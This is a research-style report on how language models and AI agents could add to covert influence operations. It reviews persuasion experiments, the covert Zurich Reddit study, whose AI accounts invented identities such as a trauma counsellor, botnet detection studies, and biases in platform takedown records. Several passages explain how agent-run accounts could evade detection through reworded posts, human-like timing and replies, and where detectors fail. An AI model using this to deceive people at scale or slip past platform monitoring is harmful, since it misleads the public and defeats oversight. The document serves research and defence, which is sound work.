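In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), Bai, Voelkel and colleagues tested messages on issues people already had views about. Their three experiments, from late 2022, used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and had 4,829 American participants. On a 0-to-100 scale, an AI message raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points and for an assault weapons ban by 1.8. Messages written by ordinary people, not professional propagandists, raised support by 3.4 and 2.4 points respectively. Neither difference between AI and human messages was statistically significant. About 94% of the people who read an AI message on assault weapons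 thought a human had written it.

Both experiments are dated, because the models were already old when the results came out. The closest later evidence is the survey by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, in which articles from a Russian-linked site were about equally persuasive before and after the site adopted AI. The quality ratio for a single piece of text has therefore stayed close to 1 in direct comparisons with human writing. Today's models may well do better, but the more recent experiments have mostly tested conversation.

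### Conversation and a single message

None of the experiments here includes a scripted bot, because a script can't hold a real conversation. If a person might raise any of 20 points at each turn, there are 20⁶, or 64 million, possible conversations by the sixth turn, too many to write replies for in advance. A script could instead keep one stock answer for each point and ignore what came before, but it would repeat itself as soon as the person said it hadn't answered the question. Any gain from conversation over a conventional bot network's automated accounts therefore comes from language models.

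Not all of the gain in persuasiveness is due to agents. An employee who pastes a chatbot's replies into a chat should persuade each person about as well as an agent using the same model, though the employee would hold fewer conversations.

The largest study of AI conversation is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Some participants instead read a 200-word message by one of the same models. On a 0–100 scale of agreement, conversation moved people further than the message did, by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the immediate effect.

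Part of this gain may come from length. Most people can read 200 words in about a minute, so participants who had conversations spent much longer on the subject and saw more arguments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that the number of factual claims a model made strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised their average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. A long article might supply the same facts, though many people would stop reading before the end.

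In two studies of controversial issues in the United States, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*) found that messages that used interaction to encourage people to think were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did find that conversation helps. Their result is probably more reliable because their study is much larger, but the size of the advantage seems to depend on the design.

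Claims did not have to be true to persuade people. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But falsehood does not seem to have been what persuaded people, since another model made more false claims when told to invent information and was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims quickly.

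The researchers made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as an unmodified GPT-4o from August 2024, which matters especially for operators who avoid commercial models. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 drafts by Llama. This raised Llama's effect from about six points to nine. The training required more than 56,000 conversations with each person's change of opinion recorded. Operators rarely have such records, and one who copied this method exactly would still depend on OpenAI to choose the replies.

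### What personal information adds

Many fears about AI propaganda concern messages tailored to each reader. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reported early support for these fears from seven small studies in which ChatGPT wrote effective messages for people with particular personality traits, political leanings or moral values.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested tailored persuasion in debates with 900 participants. Each participant debated either a person or GPT-4, and the opponent either did or did not receive information about them, such as their age and politics. The debates also covered topics on which people held weak, moderate or strong opinions, which made 12 conditions in total. When the two kinds of opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive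 than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. This figure measures how often GPT-4 came out ahead, not the share of people whose minds it changed, and a tiny advantage in each debate could produce it.

The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that finding in September 2026 because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*). The odds of greater agreement were 49% higher with the information, but the 95% interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the data fit anything from no benefit to a large one.

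Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had far more participants and could estimate the benefit of personalisation much more precisely. It added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for tailored messages.

Responding to individuals may still be useful, because people volunteer their objections in conversation and a model can answer them without a profile of the person. Profiles like those the MEK-aligned operation compiled may help an operator decide whom to approach, which affects reach, but they probably add little once the conversation has started.

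### Newer models and skilled people

Until 2025, chatbots did no better than ordinary campaign material. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 Americans that compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with videos by human advocates. In the first, the chatbot and a three-minute video each added about 13 percentage points to support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower, in-state college fees. About five points remained after five weeks. The second compared the chatbot with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and again the chatbot did no better.

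Models released months later did better. In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le tested four models on 12,988 people (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). The models raised support for the same fee policy by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, they moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement in the earlier study. These figures imply quality ratios of 1.5 and 2.3. But the video took a minute at most, while the typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

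In a second experiment, with 6,157 participants in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Telling the models to use facts and evidence made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11. Chen, Kalla and Le also found no link between citing sources or numbers and changing opinions. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that factual claims drive persuasion, so the best technique may depend on the model.

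Most of these experiments concern policies, not votes. The main exception is *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), which tested 12 models in three elections and found that conversations could shift voters' preferences. Chen, Kalla and Le note that Lin and colleagues compared these effects with those of political advertisements only indirectly, using advertisement figures from earlier experiments with other participants.

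The most demanding comparison between AI and human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

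| Human persuaders | Their effect on a 0–100 scale | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best of 1,154 members of the public | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after studying the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was nearly three times as persuasive as random members of the public and about one and a half times as persuasive as elite debaters who had not studied it. None of the 275 people tested individually was clearly more persuasive than AI.

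AI's advantage depended on speed and length. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

A covert agent would face much the same limits. An account on X that instantly answers every objection with 300 words and a dozen statistics does not look like an ordinary citizen's. In the experiment, participants rated AI as more human when it wrote short, slow replies. An agent posing as a person would probably lose much of AI's advantage over experts, though it would still be about twice as persuasive as a random member of the public. The comparison with the public is more relevant to an operation that employs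 inexperienced staff.

The gap between AI and real troll farm staff may be smaller. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues stopped everyone from copying and pasting, to keep AI text out of the human conversations. Troll farm staff can paste prepared arguments, so they would be faster.

### Actions, and what lasts

Participants give up nothing by changing a survey answer, so researchers have also measured actions. In the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

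*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 could persuade 14,779 British participants to sign one of eight real petitions with their own names and email addresses. The conversations had sizeable effects on behaviour. However, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that effects on attitudes and on behaviour in that work could be unrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at producing action. An operator who wants people to protest or stay at home on election day therefore can't assume that the model that changes attitudes most in surveys will achieve this.

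Most of the effect on attitudes also fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

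A 1.9-point effect so long after one short chat is still notable. But an operation trying to influence an election would need to reach people in the last few weeks before the vote, or contact them repeatedly.

### The University of Zurich's covert experiment

The closest thing to a field test took place on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and award a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI-run accounts to reply to these posts without telling anyone.

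*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract, describes the method and results. Software randomly assigned each post to one of three arms. In one, the models saw only the post. In another, they also received the author's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from the person's earlier posts. In the third, a version of GPT-4o trained on successful past comments wrote the replies. The system produced 16 drafts for each post, a model chose one in a knockout tournament, and an account published it, usually after a delay of about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment, so the operation was not fully autonomous.

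In the first two arms, 17% and 18% of comments won deltas, compared with 9% in the arm trained on past comments and 3% of human comments. Personal information again made almost no difference. The version with personal information did better than 98% of individual users who had an established record of winning deltas.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had finished, and told users on 26 April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers replied that the subject's importance justified breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, and that asking for consent would have made the study impossible. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning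 but at first declined to stop publication, saying the risks were minimal and the findings important.

Reddit said it was considering legal action. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers apologised, promised not to publish and stopped using the data. Retraction Watch later found that the researchers had not followed recommendations from their university's ethics committee.

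The ethical failings don't make the numbers wrong, but the numbers are weak evidence for other reasons. The accounts could invent whatever life story suited the argument. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a past trauma, and about 65% appealed to personal experience. The experiment therefore compared AI that lied freely with people who were presumably mostly honest. The result is relevant to the danger, since a real operation would lie too, but it doesn't show what AI added, because human trolls can also claim to be trauma counsellors.

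Excluding deleted posts may also have raised the success rate. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but kept only the 478 that were not later deleted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals for the whole experiment of 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, a rate of under 8%. This is about half the average of the three arms in the abstract. If the human figure included comments on deleted posts, the comparison favoured AI.

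The human figure also covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote one careless line, while the AI comments had a median length of 226 words and were each chosen from 16 drafts. The comparison with experienced users is fairer, and the AI still did very well there.

The forum is the largest obstacle to applying the result elsewhere. Its users ask strangers to change their minds and read the replies, while most people who express a political opinion elsewhere online have not asked for a reply. Users award a "delta" to replies that persuade them, but a delta can also mark a small concession, and nobody checked whether the person still held the new view a week later.

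### From the experiment to the field

Chen, Kalla and colleagues also tested how many people would talk to a political chatbot outside a survey. Their advertisements on Meta's platforms offered people $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw them, 73 (about one in 113) made at least two statements to the chatbot. A covert operation might get an even lower rate, because it would not pay people and could not present itself as a university.

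Suppose an operation contacts a million strangers and one in 1,000 finishes a conversation. If the conversation makes one in ten of those 1,000 people change sides, a ten-point effect, the operation has changed 100 minds, or one in 10,000 people contacted. If the same share of the effect lasts as in the long follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, about 14 of those 100 people will still hold the new opinion several months later.

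People who would not join a paid survey may also respond differently from those who do. Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that participants recruited through a survey platform were more willing to engage with the chatbot than those recruited through the advertisements. An operator's contacts can leave at any moment, whereas survey participants have a reason to stay.

Whether people know they are talking to an AI seems to matter less. Chen, Kalla and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot was another person and others that it was an AI, and found no difference in persuasion either immediately or after five weeks. An operation therefore gains little persuasive power by hiding that its accounts are automated, but it still has to hide this to keep the accounts and to make the invented life stories believable.

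Opposing messages probably reduce the effect further. Study participants hear only one side, while voters also hear from rival campaigns, friends and journalists. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested the effect of telling people that ChatGPT was politically biased before a three-round conversation in which it tried to correct a mistaken belief about economics. People who read this message were less persuaded. An account that other users accuse of working for a foreign government might also be less persuasive.

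Researchers largely have to guess how much to discount an experimental result. Chen, Kalla and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video advertisement's effect in a survey would survive on YouTube. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest figure and estimated that advertisements cost $100 for each voter persuaded, compared with $48 to $74 for chatbots.

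That comparison favours chatbots, because the researchers did not discount the chatbots' effect. With the experts' median of 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per voter. Applying the same discount to chatbots would raise their cost to between $340 and $530. The models in these estimates were no more persuasive than advertisements. Newer ones would do better, but probably not by enough to close the gap. A covert agent would not have to pay to advertise for participants, but it would have to find willing people some other way.

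### What the gain is worth to an operator

Low uptake also limits how much agents save. In the example above, the first messages to a million people could be identical, so a script could send them. Only 1,000 people would then have a full conversation. At 14 minutes each, the median in the experiments with debaters, those conversations would take 233 hours of staff time. At the wages in Musser's cost model, that time would cost about $330 to $2,200, which any state and most firms could afford.

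Agents that kept to human length and speed would still persuade more people than untrained staff. Suppose agents writing full-length replies changed 100 minds per million people contacted. By the ratios in the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, agents limited to human length and speed would change about 75, and untrained staff about 36, a difference of around 40 per million. This is only a rough conversion, because the study measured average agreement rather than how many people changed sides.

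The labour saving matters when many contacts lead to conversations. If one contact in ten did, as might happen in small forums where members expect to talk to one another, the million contacts would produce 100,000 conversations, which would take more than 23,000 hours. Agents could handle that workload, but few operators could hire enough people to do so.

Even rare conversations could make a large difference compared with a scripted network, because passive viewing has so little effect. The earlier invented example assumed that each viewing moved a person by 0.001 points on a 100-point scale, so a million viewings would add up to 1,000 points. If one viewer in 1,000 also had a conversation that moved them by ten points, the conversations would add 10,000 points. The total would be 11,000 points, a quality ratio of about 11 compared with the scripts, although almost all viewers would be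 moved no more than before.

An agent that talked to the same people for months might be more persuasive than these figures suggest. The experiments measured the effect of a single conversation between strangers, or of a few on different subjects. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective, and that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations with AI would sustain or compound their effects.

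## Detection: whether agent accounts last longer, and what takedown data miss

A persuasive agent is of little use to an operator if the platform removes its accounts before anyone reads their posts, which is why the uplift formula includes a survival term. Nobody has published a comparison of how long agent-run and scripted accounts last on a real platform, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from tests of detection methods and from platforms' records of what they removed.

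### How investigators find a network

A network of fake accounts is easier to find than a single one, which can be hard to tell from a real account, because accounts in a network share patterns that independent people rarely do. They may repeat the same wording, links or hashtags, post within moments of one another, or keep the same working hours. They may share infrastructure, such as devices, internet addresses or the websites they promote. Their histories may also look odd, for instance if dozens of accounts lay dormant for years and then took up the same cause in one week. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* describes how researchers have adapted these methods to look for repeated speech and reused video on TikTok, where there is less text to compare.

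A language model mainly weakens the first of these signals, since it can word every post differently. It does not change where an account connects from or when someone opened it. Timing and interaction patterns also stay the same if a person or a script still decides when to post and the model only writes. An agent that chooses when to post and replies to different people may look more like an independent user. This is the best reason to think that agent-run accounts could outlast both AI-assisted and scripted ones.

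Meta says its detection methods still work, though it can judge this only from the networks it found. Every network in its August 2026 report used some generative AI, and Meta found them all through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, which it considers hard to mask entirely. One network, run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, used language models to write unique articles for its websites, but a cluster of its accounts posted identical messages in quick succession.

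Platforms also hold technical data that outsiders never see. Most academic tests use only public posts and profiles, so they probably understate what a platform could detect.

### The fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found the fox8 botnet by searching Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase common in ChatGPT's refusals. The search returned 12,226 posts from 9,112 accounts. When they checked 100 of the accounts by hand, about three quarters seemed to belong to people quoting ChatGPT. Several of the others linked to the same three websites, and a search for those links led to the botnet's 1,140 accounts.

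There were other clues besides the error messages. The three websites shared an IP address and were registered within two days of one another. The accounts also followed each other in a dense cluster, and a pair of them was about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as a pair in a comparison group of accounts that had discussed AI.

Examining the accounts one at a time worked badly. Botometer, a widely used tool that analyzes more than 1,000 features of an account, rated almost all the accounts as human. Yang and Menczer then built a detector on OpenAI's classifier for AI-written text. On a test set with equal numbers of bots and people, it scored 0.84 on F1, which combines the share of bots caught with the share of flags that are correct (1 is perfect). But it also flagged 815 (41%) of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts. They checked the 250 with the highest scores, and only a few looked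 suspicious. Even the text "thank you" scored over 60 out of 100, above the detector's threshold of 52.7 for flagging an account.

The tools are now out of date, and Yang and Menczer expected later botnets to stop posting refusals. They found this botnet because its operator was careless, so the case is weak evidence of how well a careful operator would avoid detection.

### Generated accounts in the laboratory

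Researchers can generate their own bots to study ones that have not been detected. In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng and Carley (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to create 45,745 accounts arguing about an invented song-writing competition. They compared the accounts' 77,037 posts with averages for real bots and people from about 200 million X users. The generated posts had nearly four times as many hashtags and almost twice as many first-person pronouns. They had hardly any emotional language, averaging 0.003 positive words per post, compared with about three in real posts.

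These differences could help a platform, but they are differences between averages, and Ng and Carley did not build a detector to test whether they identify individual accounts. An existing detector gave the generated accounts an average bot score of only 0.36, and the scores varied so widely that it evidently classified many of the accounts as human. Changing the model's instructions removed some of the differences but not others. The accounts' networks also differed from real ones, but that result mostly reflects the simulator, which used a fixed formula to determine whom each account interacted with, whereas an agent would choose for itself.

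In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) mixed 1,000 accounts run by GPT-4o-mini with 1,907 real Reddit users from six news forums. The bots' task was to spread disinformation about subjects such as the war in Ukraine while joining in ordinary discussion, and the model decided which posts to answer. The researchers trained 11 detectors on part of this collection and tested them on another part, then did the same with older collections of Twitter accounts. The table gives the accuracy of four detectors.

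| What the detector uses | Cresci-15 (Twitter) | TwiBot-20 (Twitter) | BotSim (Reddit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile and activity figures | 97.0% | 85.0% | 75.7% |
| Text | 96.2% | 71.3% | 50.8% |
| Text and profile | 95.1% | 85.1% | 67.6% |
| Interactions, with text and profile | 98.5% | 86.8% | 89.9% |

About two thirds of the BotSim accounts were human, so a detector that called every account human would have been right 66% of the time. The text detector did worse than that, and adding profile data barely improved on it.

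A design flaw helps explain why interactions still seem to expose bots in the last row. Qiao and colleagues collected the real users' posts in advance, so no person in the data ever replied to a bot, and a detector could learn to look for accounts that people ignored. When they reversed some of the interactions to imitate people replying to bots, accuracy initially fell. On real platforms, such replies may become more common as bots get better at conversation, so agents could weaken this signal too.

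Newer detectors have since recovered the lost accuracy, at least on these datasets. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined profiles, text and the order in which each account posted, shared and replied. It was 98.46% accurate on the fox8 data and 97.50% on BotSim.

Both figures come from training and testing on the same botnet. The human accounts' posts in the fox8 data also date from years before ChatGPT, so a detector may have partly learned to tell old posts from new ones. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that such benchmarks often exaggerate accuracy. It recommends comparing bots with real people who post just as often, and testing detectors on later data and other platforms.

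Even if a detector really were 98% accurate, a platform could not ban accounts on its evidence alone when agents are rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 accounts were agents, a detector that correctly classified 98% of agents and 98% of people would catch 980 agents but also flag 1,980 people. About two thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to people.

### Campaigns planted among real Telegram channels

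Detectors that look for coordination avoid some of these problems because they compare accounts with one another. *TeleTwin* tested five of them against campaigns whose member channels the researchers already knew. The researchers collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. They then added fictional campaigns of five to 20 channels, written by an open-weight model, to their copy of the data, without posting anything on Telegram itself. Each added channel published ten ordinary posts a day, plus either one or four that pushed an invented story.

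Each detector's score is the chance that it ranked a campaign channel as more suspicious than a real one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An older detector that looks for identical text scored 1 against campaigns that copied and pasted, but 0.36 to 0.53 when each channel used its own words. Another older detector, which looks for shared timing, scored 0.95 to 0.97 on synchronised campaigns and about 0.5 on others.

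A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better. It scored 1.00 against every campaign with four posts a day per channel, including those that mixed English and Russian, so rewording does not hide a busy campaign. With one post a day, its scores were 0.87 and 0.94, but on average no more than one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. In the hardest case, catching eight of ten campaign channels would have meant also flagging 16.6% of the real ones, or about 32 channels. The false alarms included 27% of all channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones and no Israeli ones.

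All five detectors failed when the researchers repeated the test inside a simulated Telegram, where language models also ran the ordinary channels. Those channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as real ones do, so the campaign did not stand out. This makes simulated platforms a poor place to test detectors. Detectors could have the same problem on real platforms if ordinary users let AI write more of their posts.

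The planted channels' ordinary posts responded to the day's news, but the researchers had fixed the timing and content of the campaign posts in advance. The campaigns did not adapt to readers or detectors, so the results mostly concern AI as a writing tool. The detectors also had no technical data and only two weeks of history for each campaign channel, while a platform would have more of both.

### Behaviour, and how long a network lasts

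An account's behaviour may identify it as a troll sooner than its text does. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) studied 12,064 Reddit users from 2015 to 2018, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency. Detectors that used only the sequence of each account's actions reached an average F1 score of up to 94.9 out of 100, compared with 91.2 for detectors that used its text. After three actions, the scores were 91.4 and 74.2 respectively. The trolls tended to start new threads, rarely replied to anyone, and were twice as likely as other users to post again within a minute.

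Agents probably would not behave like this. An agent built for conversation would reply often, so it would lack the habit that most distinguished the Russian staff. Even among the 99 trolls, Schneider and colleagues found 18 who behaved more like ordinary users. Agents may well have telltale habits of their own, but a platform would have to catch some agents before it could learn what those habits are.

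An investigator who finds one account in a network can often trace the rest, so each account also puts the others at risk. Suppose each of 100 accounts has a 1% chance each month of exposing the whole network. The network has a 37% chance of surviving the month (0.99¹⁰⁰). If agents halve the risk for each account, the chance rises to 61%. But if the operator also uses the cheaper labour to run 300 accounts, it falls to 22%. An operator may therefore have to choose between running more accounts and making the network last longer.

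### The takedown record, 2024 to 2026

Platforms' published takedowns ought to show whether agents are spreading, but each company counts differently.

| Platform and period | Networks | Accounts or channels removed | Average per network | Largest following reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, January to April 2024 | 15 | 3,001 | 200 | Over 2 million |
| Google, three campaigns from January 2026 | 3 | 244 | 81 | None |
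| Google, two campaigns from April 2026 | 2 | 123 | 62 | None |
| Meta, mainly January to June 2026 | 12 | 1,713 | 143 | 248,000 |

The TikTok totals are from TechBriefly's *No more secrets* (2024). The Boston Globe (2024) reported that the network with over two million followers was a pro-Ukrainian campaign aimed at Ukrainians, and that another, aimed at Iraqis, had 448,000 followers. The following year, TikTok removed three networks around the Philippine midterm elections, according to the South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down ‘covert influence networks’ targeting Philippines midterm elections*.

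Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) lists two Bengali-language campaigns, with 40 and 57 YouTube channels, and a third with 147 channels linked to China. *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists two campaigns aimed at Colombia's presidential election, one with 13 channels linked to Argentina and one with 110 linked to Chile. The entries give each campaign's language and political slant, but no subscriber numbers or information about AI.

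Meta gives the most detail. One Israeli network for hire had 1,259 of the 1,713 accounts across the 12 networks, and the median network had about 35. Together the networks had about 780,000 followers, counting a person more than once if they followed several Pages or networks. The largest TikTok network two years earlier had more than twice as many, although the two companies may count followers differently.

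Meta has referred to AI more often over time. Its report for the first quarter of 2025 covered three networks, and SC Media's *Meta takes down covert propaganda networks* mentions AI-generated personas in the Chinese one. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) included a case study of Pakistani activity that used AI widely. By August 2026, Meta was reporting AI use in 12 out of 12 networks. This is good evidence that AI has become normal in influence operations, though some of the increase may come from Meta looking harder for it. The count does not show whether the networks used agents, because a profile picture made with AI was enough to qualify.

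These numbers don't form a consistent series either. Meta reported every quarter until early 2025, then combined two quarters in one report and switched to two reports a year. The labels changed too, so the report for the "second half" of 2026 mostly covers the first half. Meta also chooses which networks to describe. A rise from three networks to 12 could reflect a longer period and a different selection as easily as more activity.

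Takedown data miss some fake accounts because platforms classify them as spam or fraud rather than as influence operations. For the second half of 2025, Meta reported removing one network that targeted the European Economic Area, but acted against about 1.8 billion fake Facebook accounts worldwide. In the Philippines, TikTok reported three networks alongside more than a million fake or spam accounts. Meta's August report also describes 575,000 mostly dormant accounts from Pakistan, which someone had probably created to use or sell once they had aged, and which Meta treated as fraud. If a platform's automatic defences removed a thousand accounts run by political AI agents in their first week, the platform would probably count them as spam, and nobody would learn that an influence operation had failed.

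### Why removed networks are a biased sample

Suppose there are 100 conventional networks and 100 agent-run ones, and platforms catch 80% of the conventional networks but only 20% of the agent-run ones. The public record will contain 80 conventional networks and 20 agent-run ones, so agents will appear to run a fifth of all networks when they actually run half.

The ratio of conventional to agent networks in the takedown record equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of their catch rates. Here that is 1 × (80/20), or four to one. The recorded ratio would be the same if platforms caught both types equally well and there were four times as many conventional networks as agent networks. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the record unless they know the catch rates.

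Misclassification makes this worse, because a platform may remove an agent-run network without realising that agents ran it, as Meta perhaps did with the Iranian accounts that posed as Americans. If the platform recognises only half of the 20 agent-run networks it catches, its records will list 90 conventional networks and ten agent-run ones.

Trends in takedown counts can mislead too. If the number of agent-run networks tripled from 100 to 300 while the share that platforms caught fell from 20% to 7%, the number reported would rise only from 20 to 21. Meta's remark that it has not seen agents used extensively at scale is compatible with such hidden growth, and so is the fall in posting that Two Six Technologies measured on X. But both are also compatible with there being few agents, and the possibility of hidden networks is not evidence that they exist.

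Researchers can measure how much fake activity a platform catches by planting some themselves. NATO StratCom COE bought fake comments on advertisements and counted how many appeared. After 72 hours, it had received 340% of the expected number on Instagram, about 25% on X, 21% on YouTube and none on TikTok, though the sellers may have failed to deliver some of the missing comments. These figures are for conventional accounts. A similar test with harmless agents would measure the catch rate for agents, but unlike the Zurich experiment, it would have to avoid deceiving real users.

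Another approach is to estimate the total number of networks by comparing two investigators' lists, as ecologists estimate a fish population from two catches. If a platform finds 30 networks, outside researchers find 20, and ten are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 10, or 60. The method assumes that the lists are independent and that every network is about equally easy to find, but neither is likely here. Companies tip one another off, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, and a network that is hard for one investigator to find is probably hard for the other.

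### Whether an undetected operation can be large

Even so, a sceptic could argue that the missing networks probably have small audiences and so don't matter much. More readers means more people who might report an account, and popular posts attract journalists and rival campaigns. If each reader has a one in 100,000 chance of exposing an operation, one with 10,000 readers has about a 10% chance of being discovered, while one with a million is almost certain to be.

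This is a reasonable presumption for one operation that goes viral on a major platform, but it depends on readers noticing something wrong, which convincing agents would make less likely. If each reader has a one in ten million chance of exposing the operation, one with a million readers has only about a 10% chance of being discovered. Takedown reports also show that networks can win large audiences before anyone removes them. The pro-Ukrainian network on TikTok had passed two million followers by the time it was removed. People may not realize that an account is fake even when they can easily see how large its audience is.

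Small operations can also add up. A thousand networks with a thousand readers each would reach a million people, yet no single network would look important. Agents are better suited to running such networks than scripts or human staff.

The number of accounts is not a reliable guide to influence either. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, modelled how far posts could spread from the accounts in state-backed campaigns that Twitter had identified. Results varied widely, but in several campaigns the accounts were at least as well placed to spread material as the same number of the network's most central users. The model estimates potential spread, not persuasion, and the study covers only campaigns that were caught. Even so, the results give little reason to assume that a small operation is harmless.

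Outside researchers sometimes find activity that the platforms have not announced. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) identified at least 25 accounts that promoted protests planned for 25 March, which never took place. Such researchers can examine public videos but see very little of private chats, and Telegram, which moderates lightly, publishes no takedown data.

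## Direct tests of what a model adds

To measure uplift directly, researchers would have to run similar operations with and without agents and compare how much each influenced its audience. Nobody seems to have published such a trial, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each tested part of what one would require.

### A trial with three arms

Suppose researchers recruit teams of three people with similar experience and randomly assign each team one set of tools: scripts, a language model as a writing aid, or agents. Each team gets a month and $3,000 to raise support for the same proposal, such as closing a fictional town's centre to cars. Each team campaigns on its own closed social network of 200 members. The members have agreed to take part, know that some accounts may be fake, and learn afterwards which ones were. Some networks have no campaign.

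| Comparison | What differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts and no campaign | Whether anyone is running an operation | What a conventional bot network achieves |
| Writing aid and scripts | A model drafts text, but people choose and post it | What AI adds as a writing tool |
| Agents and writing aid | The model also chooses and carries out steps | What autonomy adds |
| Agents and scripts | Both of the above | The whole uplift over a conventional network |

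The budget has to cover running the model and setting up the software. Teams also need practice with their tools, or a poor result for agents might only reflect inexperience. If the researchers record posts, removals and views as well as opinions, they can tell which term of the uplift formula changed. Tripling the number of posts gives the same uplift as tripling the change in belief per view, but a platform would counter them differently.

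If comparison with the networks without a campaign shows that the scripts had almost no effect, the uplift ratio becomes useless. For example, if scripts move opinion by 0.1 points, give or take a point, agents that move it by two points could be 20 times as effective or only slightly better. The researchers should report the difference in points as well as the ratio.

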